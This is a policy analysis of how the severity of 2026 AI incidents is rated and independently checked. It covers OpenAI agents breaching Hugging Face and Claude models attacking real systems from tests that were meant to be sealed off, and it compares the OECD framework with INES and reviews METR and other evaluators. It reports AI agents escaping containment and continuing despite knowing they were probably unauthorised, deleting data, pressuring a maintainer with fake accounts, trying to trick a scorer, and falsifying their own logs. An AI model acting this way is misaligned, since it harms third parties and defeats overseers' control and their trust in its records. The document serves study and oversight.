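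The framework covers OpenAI's released models, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", when the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was internal. It got around its controls, so the framework probably covers it, but OpenAI would have to decide that before the rest of the procedure applied.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

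After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic began checking whether its model, Claude, had ever reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. By 30 July it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and announced three incidents, all in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. A misconfiguration in the tests had given Claude access to the open internet, although its instructions said it was in a simulation.

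The incidents had consequences for outside parties. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Another downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. A third broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties and stopped when it identified them as real.

Anthropic's July search, which relied on an AI agent to go through the records, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator that was about to investigate. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported the discovery in September. METR's investigation had thus improved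 the record before it properly started, because Anthropic had to collect its files for an outside evaluator.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, or roughly 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and, in Anthropic's judgement, no others at least as severe.

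This is a far more thorough search than any other developer has described in these cases. It found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works, but the test was fairly easy because Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. Anthropic also tried out new monitors that look for reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning, and reports that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried the company most. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. The monitors and the wider search are different tools, but both depend on one model reading another's account of its actions, so this result is a reason to be cautious about the search too.

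Anthropic's earlier reply also did not cover what people knew before the search. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity, such as unexpected network traffic, before 23 July. The office also asks whether anyone had collected the network logs, and whose job it was to review them. OpenAI answered the equivalent question about Hugging Face by describing the signs its team saw in May, and that account turned out to be one of the most important parts of the story.

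### Anthropic's corrected explanation

In July Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the model. It said Claude had attacked real targets because it apparently believed they were part of the exercise. In September, 41 days later, the company withdrew that explanation. Claude had regularly written that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic now thought the model had been reckless and had read the evidence with a bias towards conclusions that let it continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

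Anthropic revised its grade, calling the incidents "serious" and worse than anything in the safety documents it publishes with its models, though not a new kind of misalignment. It also published a table that rates the behaviour of three of the models from green to red. Mythos 5 got red for ignoring strong evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic calls these ratings subjective, but they are closer to a severity scale than anything else in the 2026 cases. The company also released the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis.

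The error in the July explanation favored Anthropic, because a wrongly configured test is easier to fix than a reckless model. The company says it made the error because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and took the model's statements about its own beliefs too literally. That is a plausible excuse, and the quick disclosure did more good than OpenAI's silence in Australia. But Anthropic could have been both quick and accurate by announcing the incidents in July and leaving the cause open, as a nuclear regulator leaves the final rating open when it rates an event "at least" a certain level.

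The September assessment covered only those four incidents. Anthropic wrote that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in them. The assessment left out a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In October, Anthropic called that conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. The September statement was accurate about the four incidents, but a reader could easily have taken it as a description of the model's behavior in general.

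### The evidence for "significantly less severe"

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another group of cases, from tests and from its own staff's use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind an access restriction or a fee, and getting around the limits of a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were "significantly less severe" than the incidents it had announced in July and September.

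The grade may well be right, but outsiders have little evidence for it. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly because the organisations had asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. To test the comparison, a reader would need to know what Claude reached in each case, how long it had access and what changed as a result. The published transcript for the worst of the earlier incidents includes this kind of detail.

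The categories alone don't show how serious the incidents were. Getting around a browsing limit sounds minor, but running commands on somebody else's server sounds rather like the earlier break-ins. The difference must lie in how far Claude went and what harm followed, and the public has to rely mainly on Anthropic's account of both.

"Less severe" is also a comparison with the worst incidents that Anthropic has disclosed, so many worrying events would qualify. An INES level is based on published criteria, so an event's level does not drop because the same plant has had a worse one. Similarly, when Anthropic said of its September search that it had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", it could still have found less severe ones.

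Government officials are better placed to judge, because Anthropic notified each of the agencies and briefed the White House. They could contradict the company if they thought it was playing the cases down. Their silence would be only weak evidence for Anthropic's grade, though, because an agency that asked for anonymity has its own reasons not to discuss a weakness in its website. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the events prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems. The directive suggests that officials took the cases seriously, but it does not contradict Anthropic's grade, since an event can call for action even if it is much milder than a break-in that deletes records.

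### Did OpenAI have to report Hugging Face?

Californian officials considered the breach below the state's threshold. Fischer and Presta write that no escape by an AI agent has so far clearly met the American definition. But The Next Web relays reports that California's attorney general is investigating the hack, after 15 states demanded that evidence be preserved. A state's prosecutors can therefore take an interest in an event that the developer did not have to report.

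In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, and commentators disagree about whether it had to. Writing for a training firm, Hennis (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act may not have required the report.

A break-in at a platform for sharing AI models doesn't clearly fit any of the harms listed in the Act, though compromised servers could arguably count as damaged property. European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

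The other is the model. The Act's rules for general-purpose models exclude those used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue this puts testing out of the Act's reach. Zhang makes a similar point in Huxiu's article, saying that the law is written for finished products, while the escapes happened during testing. If that reading is correct, the Act does not cover many of the incidents of 2026.

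OpenAI could not rely on the exemption for everything its agents did if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market in July. OpenAI does not describe that model as internal-only, and agents running it also took part in the incident and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

Fischer and Presta cite an article on the legal website Lawfare, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), for the view that the Act's definition arguably would not cover the attack. But the article holds that the Hugging Face incident was reportable and that future incidents may not be. It therefore supports the worry that European law has a gap, though not the claim that the Hugging Face attack falls outside the Act's definition.

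For OpenAI, the Code of Practice is the stronger reason to report. As a signatory, it had promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches, and an intrusion across dozens of servers almost certainly qualifies. It is odd, though, that a company's duty to report a serious incident should depend more on the commitments it has signed than on what its agents did.

### RubyGems and the narrow reading

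A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no incident report. OpenAI did not report the German wiki case either. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading its duty to report narrowly, since the one case it did report, Hugging Face, appears to be the most serious of its known security incidents.

Euractiv's headline overstates the evidence by presenting the missing report as a failure to follow EU rules. In the article, the outlet acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. By OpenAI's account, nothing in the RubyGems case needed reporting. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a flaw, but an attempt that caused none of the listed harms would be a near miss, which falls outside the definition. The wiki incident is even harder to classify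 as reportable, because nobody has identified a security breach or measurable harm there.

Even if the silence was lawful, it delayed the argument about how serious the event was by four months. OpenAI's agents had been active on RubyGems in May, and outside researchers revealed the case in September. The argument then began in public, and officials had no company report to examine. A French nuclear operator would have had to notify its regulator first and argue about the severity level afterwards.

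### What the AI Office did

On 29 August, less than four weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that the office had sent its first information requests. Huxiu reports that they went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although the Commission has not published the full list. In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

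The evidence that the Commission opened an investigation is weaker. Euronews reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient before it sent its requests. Constantin, who relays the report, notes that The Next Web had not verified it independently and that Virkkunen did not name either company in the speech. Fischer and Presta state as a fact that the office opened an investigation into Hugging Face, but they link to the same Euronews article.

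It is safest to say that the AI Office is using its power to demand information, and that one news organisation reports this is part of an inquiry into two named companies. If the report is accurate, a public authority has told both developers that their own accounts of an incident were not enough, but it has not told them that they graded the incidents wrongly. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still thought it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident at all.

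## The OECD framework and severity scales for AI incidents

When OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and Anthropic called some of its own cases "significantly less severe", the companies had no shared severity scale to use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has come closest to providing one. It has published definitions, a reporting form and a public monitor of AI incidents. Researchers have since proposed more detailed scales, but they have published little evidence that two raters would give an incident the same rating.

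### The OECD's five terms

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. Its main distinction is between events that caused harm and events that could have caused it.

| Term | Did harm occur? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | No | Could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Serious hazard | No | Could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
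| Incident | Yes | Harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious incident | Yes | A death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm of the other kinds |
| Disaster | Yes | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope |

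The OECD's definition of a serious incident closely follows the EU AI Act's, but its threshold for an ordinary incident is much lower. Financial loss and damage to a company's reputation count as harm to property, so most break-ins would qualify. The OECD definition also covers harm during a system's development, which the Act arguably does not.

The OECD counts near misses as hazards, so its terms cover many events that the European and American laws leave out. However, the five terms do not form a single scale, because the OECD does not rank a serious hazard against a minor incident. INES ranks both kinds of event on one scale, so a level 3 near miss ranks above a level 2 event in which a worker received too high a dose. This helps near misses get attention.

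The OECD also leaves each jurisdiction to decide what counts as "serious". The definitions paper lists considerations such as reversibility and geographic scale but sets no thresholds. Two governments could therefore label the same breach differently while both following the OECD.

### The reporting form

The OECD's reporting form has 29 criteria. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 candidates from four sources, including a portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven are compulsory:

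- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

The OECD framework makes the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company that developed it optional. No criterion covers when somebody detected the event, when the victim heard about it or which safeguards worked, although submitters can add these details in their own words. Unless they say when the event was detected and when the victim was told, a reader cannot tell late detection from late reporting.

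For severity, the submitter chooses from the OECD's five terms or writes in another. The format allows more than one choice, so a submitter could label the same event both a hazard and an incident. The submitter does not have to justify the choice, whereas INES National Officers must give reasons for the level they assign.

Anyone can fill in the form, including officials, users, victims and the developer's own employees. Submitters must state their connection to the event, so a reader can tell a developer's rating from a victim's. This is an advantage over INES, where each event has one published official level. If both OpenAI and Hugging Face had filed reports, officials could have compared them.

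The framework does not assign anyone to check the answers. Perset and colleagues want reports to meet certain quality standards and suggest learning from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue whose editors review each submission. But their framework mainly defines what data a report should contain. It obliges nobody to report, though countries can add compulsory questions and their own checks.

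### How the OECD monitor finds cases

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers its cases from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. They also label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes a summary and fills in details, including the severity, from three of the articles.

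The methodology page lists only OpenAI's models for this work, so unless the OECD has changed its method, OpenAI's models have been labelling OpenAI's own incidents. There is no sign that this has helped the company, because the monitor labelled most of its entries on the Hugging Face breach as incidents.

The monitor cannot include an event that no journalist has covered. The OECD acknowledges in *AI Incidents* that cases in the media are probably a small subset of all incidents and that companies do not disclose many others. The warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May, for example, could not have entered the monitor until somebody made them public. The OECD has been developing a way for people to submit reports directly and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

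The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage of a long-running story is likely to become a separate event. Between 20 July and 27 August 2026, it created at least ten entries that covered or mentioned the Hugging Face breach, eight labelled as incidents and two as hazards.

The reasons also varied. The first entry, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), classed the breach as harm to property. A day later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classed it as disruption of critical infrastructure. On 31 July, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) labelled it a "hazard" on the grounds that no direct harm had yet occurred, although its summary describes breaches at two companies. The last of the ten, OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode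 Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), attributes the breach to a trial of a new mode for OpenAI's coding tool, whereas OpenAI traced it to cybersecurity tests.

The OECD warns users that entries may contain errors and do not represent its official views. The AI Incident Database has one record for the breach, with 12 reports attached.

Duplicates like these make the monitor's totals hard to use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and articles that combined several stories, three individual cases remained.

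### The OECD framework beside INES

| Feature | INES | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Eight, from 0 to 7, on one scale | Five terms, with actual and possible harm kept apart |
| Criteria | Harm to people and the environment, damage inside the plant, loss of defence in depth | Types of harm, with "serious" left to each country |
| Worked examples | Many, with the reasoning behind each level | Brief remarks on what counts as harm, but no graded cases |
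| National contact | A National Officer in each participating country | None |
| Provisional ratings | Yes, including "at least" a given level | No such category |
| Revision | The country can change a level, and an IAEA committee can question it | No procedure for changing a severity rating, though the OECD plans to let people add to existing reports |

Unlike INES, the OECD framework was meant to give countries a common vocabulary they could fit to their own laws, and a strict scale might have won less support. The framework's terms also cover violations of rights and breaches of computer security, which INES excludes.

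The lack of worked examples would be the easiest of these gaps to close. The OECD could publish severity ratings for a few dozen past incidents, with reasons for each, without asking any government to appoint an official or pass a law. A company that rated an event too low would then have to explain why it differed from the nearest example.

### More detailed scales

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rates the harm from each event in the AI Incident Database. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker uses 13 categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm. A language model rates the harm in each category on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

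The best published error figure is for an earlier version of the tool, which had ten categories. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot-checks that the tool's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for around 20% of incidents. On a five-level scale, a two-point error can move an event from the middle to either end. MIT now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The page reporting this doesn't include the agreement figure, and the comparison is reassuring only if the experts agree closely.

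The tool's model first extracts a list of harms from the news reports and then rates severity from that list alone, because Mylius found that commentary in the reports contributed to errors. Human raters could usefully copy this approach by setting aside a company's phrases, such as "warning shot", before choosing a level.

The tracker is unsuitable for near misses, however. "Negligible" includes events with no reported harm in a given category, so a near miss would get the lowest rating in every category, no matter how close it came to a disaster.

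Mengesha and colleagues classify trends instead of single events. For each of two periods, they estimate the amount of one kind of harm and the number of opportunities for it, then divide the first by the second. For chatbots and self-harm in the United States, they estimate that harmful or inadequate conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which users sought support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful or inadequate share fell from about 60% to 33%, so they classify the trend as "mitigating" even though total harm grew.

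They are not very confident in that result. Their uncertainty model gives "mitigating" a probability of 58.6% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. They also compared the language model that searches for cases with human assessors on two questions and found that its answers fell within the range of the humans' answers, but they acknowledge that the test was so small that its statistical significance is negligible. Cyberattacks proved unclassifiable, partly because nobody knows how many fail. The method can show whether a rising count of incidents means systems are becoming more dangerous, but not whether a developer graded a particular event correctly.

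A third proposal, from *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), is a method for deciding when an incident needs an international response. It applies eight criteria to each event in sequence and ends in one of three results: escalate, alert or discard. Some events are escalated immediately, even if no one has been harmed. These include the theft of a model's weights, a model's help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control. Later criteria cover near misses, the severity of harm and its spread across borders.

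The team tried the method on ten documented incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One of the alerts was a near miss in which researchers found an exposed database belonging to a platform for AI agents. The actual harm was 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but the team judged it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the weakness.

The method was hard to apply to harm spread thinly over many people. Two examples were a large volume of sexualised fake images and the psychological harm that some people suffer from using chatbots. Under the scale's numerical descriptions, each reached level 3 in several categories, but neither reached level 4 in any. The team escalated both cases only after grouping many small events and judging the total severe, so the result seems to have depended more on judgement than on the thresholds. Gomez and colleagues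 accept that other assessors might have decided differently, and they report no test of whether independent raters agree.

### The Hugging Face breach rated in two ways

The following rating is the author's illustration. It adapts the INES method, and no authority has adopted it for AI.

The first rating is based only on actual harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but no injuries were reported.

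Under the OECD's definitions this is an incident, because it harmed property. A rater who gives great weight to the stolen code, which Hugging Face cannot take back, could call it a serious incident. "Incident" seems the better label, since the damage was limited and Hugging Face repaired most of it.

The second rating uses defence in depth, starting with the worst possible outcome. Many companies build products on models from Hugging Face, so tampering with those models could have harmed many organisations at once. One rater might compare this with a nuclear accident at levels 5 to 7, which would allow a near-miss rating of up to 3. Another might expect heavy business losses but few deaths, compare it with levels 3 and 4, and allow at most 2. This step considers only what could have happened, so it doesn't matter here that the agents were looking for test answers and showed no interest in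 sabotage.

The rater then counts the protections that still worked.

| Protection | Did it work? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's isolation of the agents from the internet and from one another | No |
| Safeguards against hacking in OpenAI's released models | OpenAI had turned them off for the test |
| The model's own restraint | No; some agents noted that they were probably unauthorised and carried on |
| OpenAI's monitoring and response | Not in time; after an alert on 27 June, staff decided not to stop the test |
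| Hugging Face's access controls | Not on the servers that the agents entered |
| Hugging Face's detection and response | Yes, after the agents had moved through its systems over a weekend |
| Separate protection for public models | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the absence of tampering could mean either that a protection held or that the agents never tried to change anything. Raters could in good faith count either one or two remaining layers. A stricter rater might not count Hugging Face's detection, because nobody knows how often it would catch an attack like this. That would not change the level, which is the same in the INES table for zero layers and one.

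| Worst possible harm | One layer left | Two layers left |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable to levels 5–7 | 3 | 2 |
| Comparable to levels 3–4 | 2 | 1 |

The agents used the same internal service to exchange messages and to reach the internet, so one weakness undermined two protections. OpenAI also resumed its tests after the outage in July. These are aggravating factors, but under INES rules they would not raise any of the four ratings. The ratings with one layer left are already at their maximum, and with two layers left, one more failure would not have caused an accident.

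The same factors would have mattered on 27 June, before the agents reached Hugging Face. If a rater had assumed the more serious worst case and counted three remaining layers, the basic level would have been 1, and the decision to continue despite the alert could have raised it to 2. A rater using a scale of actual harm would have had almost nothing to rate.

Two honest raters could therefore put the July breach anywhere from level 1 to level 3. That range is wide, but the method shows where they disagree. Hugging Face could tell them whether its public models were separately protected, which OpenAI could not establish from its own records. A published list of worst cases for different kinds of target would narrow the disagreement about possible harm.

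### Whether AI incidents can be measured

Some people may object that a scale like INES cannot work for AI. Nuclear raters can convert releases of different radioactive substances into terabecquerels of iodine-131, but no single unit can be used to compare stolen code, a discriminatory decision and a death. There is also no agreed list of the safety layers an AI developer should have.

The missing unit matters mainly at the top of the scale. INES uses terabecquerels only from level 4 upwards, and raters grade near misses largely by judgement. At Philippsburg, for example, the dispute was about which test to apply, not how much boron was in the tanks. Most of the AI break-ins of 2026 were events of this kind, for which a nuclear rater would have had no unit either.

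AI raters could also measure some harms without a common unit. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms. The thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more member states affected and more than €100,000 in losses. An outsider could check most of these numbers. But they measure disruption and cost, so a quiet theft of a model's weights might not meet any of them.

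A stronger objection is that there is no agreed list of layers, although researchers have made a start. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of events involving AI agents and sorted the safeguards in them into 11 kinds. Their statistical analysis leaves out how well those safeguards worked because public sources covered this too poorly. Developers often have this information in their logs, and a reporting form could include a field for it.

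It would be harder to decide what counts as a reliable layer. The INES limit of about one failure in every hundred uses works reasonably well for pumps and valves, which do not look for ways around one another. An AI agent can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a barrier, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

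This gives 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. Hugging Face's log of the intrusion contains more than 17,000 recorded events, though not all of them were attempts to get past a barrier. The agents also shared their discoveries, so once one agent got past a barrier, the others could too. An AI scale should therefore count a barrier as a layer only if it has withstood persistent attempts by capable agents, and the scale would need to define how persistent those attempts must be.

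The reply that INES also relies on judgement therefore only partly answers the objection. Nuclear raters have an approved plant design, decades of records of equipment failures and a manual full of examples to guide their judgement, while AI raters have little of this so far.

An experiment could help show how much the lack of a unit matters. Researchers could give the same ten incident descriptions and written criteria to raters at AI companies, regulators and universities, working separately. If most raters chose levels within one step of each other, the lack of a unit would be a much weaker reason not to have a scale. Kumar and colleagues had a second person check every record, but they report no agreement figures because that person could see the first person's labels.

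## Independent confirmation of a developer's rating

A published scale alone would not settle the rating of the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI holds much of the evidence. Independent confirmation means a body outside the company can see the evidence behind a rating and change the rating or publicly dispute it.

### What makes confirmation work in nuclear power

National regulators such as Britain's ONR and the American NRC can confirm a rating for four reasons:

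- They have a legal right to enter the site and demand records.
- They employ technical staff who can follow the operator's reasoning.
- They have information of their own. The NRC, for example, stations resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, so it does not hear about events only from the operator.
- They have the final say on the rating.

At Shika the regulator had legal powers but no information of its own about the chain reaction, so it had nothing to confirm.

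A regulator can take the industry's money without being compromised. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but those fees are compulsory and an operator cannot choose a different regulator.

These powers apply only within a regulator's own country. No foreign regulator can demand a plant's records, the IAEA sends safety review teams only when a government invites them, and its committee on ratings can only advise. In this respect, an AI developer is more like a country than like a nuclear plant, because most of its outside reviewers come by invitation.

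The table compares the main AI arrangements with a national nuclear regulator.

| Reviewer | What it sees | Who chooses the cases | Who pays | Who may redact or delay | Can it change the grade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear regulator (Britain, United States) | Whatever it demands, plus what its inspectors observe | The regulator | The industry, mostly through compulsory fees | Officials | Yes |
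| METR, on Hugging Face | Data that OpenAI supplied | OpenAI set the dates, and its agreement with METR set the questions | METR, with free computing from OpenAI | OpenAI could redact | No |
| METR, at Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Unclear | METR takes no fee | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | No, but it can publish its disagreement |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Material for an agreed topic | OpenAI and the assessor | METR takes no fee; the others' terms are less clear | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | No |
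| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers submit, and records of its own tests | The institute, among the models it receives | The British government | Unclear | No |
| EU AI Office | Documents it demands and models it evaluates | The office | The EU | Officials | It can find that a company should have reported, and the company can then face a fine |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Unclear | Unclear | Probably the companies that hire them | Unclear | Unclear |

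### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, is the most detailed outside account of an AI incident so far. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The work was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data.

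They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's July account as agents breaking in to steal the solutions to a test.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small, easily spotted experiments. It saw no sign that an agent had erased evidence, but could not rule it out. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because faulty equipment does not alter its own maintenance log. A reviewer of an AI incident may need a second record that the agents could not access.

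METR had two records to compare: the agents' transcripts and the messages on their main message board. OpenAI first gave it about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler rule. METR then took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that sent it. It estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board that week. Both records came from OpenAI, but the check was much better than accepting the company's word that the files were complete.

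The scope was narrower than the findings might suggest. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything METR read dated from 7 July or later. This excluded the warning signs in May and the days after 13 July, when agents compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary for Redwood, lists other excluded questions: how well the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. Someone rating the breach by defence in depth would need answers to the first two.

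The investigators also had too much text to read, with many transcripts millions of words long or more, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the breach, to help review them. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. It once failed to make clear that an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a misleading description. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deliberate deception by its AI assistants. The other model, which accounted for about 95% of the activity, was unavailable because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

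OpenAI could redact anything not already public. METR could describe the main terms of the engagement, and it reports that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those METR notes. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in a private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. The investigators also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI.

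METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders. METR writes that this influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, doesn't lose access to a plant by annoying its operator.

The investigation produced valuable evidence, but it did not confirm OpenAI's grade. METR did not rate the breach or check OpenAI's own report, which it had not seen before publication.

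### METR staff inside Anthropic

A longer placement could remove some of these limits. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed in September to a role for such evaluators that includes reporting incidents. Of the private arrangements, this placement is therefore the only one whose stated purpose comes close to confirming incidents.

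The publication terms are fairly strong. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, though the company can still require narrow redactions. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets.

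These terms can still permit a lot of redaction. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

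Under similar terms, METR could announce that it thought Anthropic had graded an incident too low, but might be unable to show why. The warning would be useful, and embarrassing for Anthropic, but readers would have to choose between the two organisations' judgements without seeing why they differed.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the placement, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and that the two organisations are too close. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would probably force METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

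The point about authority is the strongest. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors have government power behind them. Still, "no" is too strong an answer, because a reviewer can do some good without that power. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while collecting files for METR, and METR's ability to publish makes it harder for Anthropic to give an account that its own records contradict.

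### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI named four outside organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a specific topic:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
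- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four has the job of reviewing how OpenAI grades its incidents, but they could still find incidents that it missed. Apollo will test the claim that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use, and METR is searching a training run for overlooked failures.

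Apollo Research had argued for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper points out that outsiders who test only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. On 12 September, Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

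Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

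That rule could seriously limit an incident review. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a manager had dismissed an alert in a conversation that left no record. Apollo could not publish the engineer's account without OpenAI's agreement. The rule protects the company from office gossip, but some of the most important facts about Hugging Face concerned what staff knew and when.

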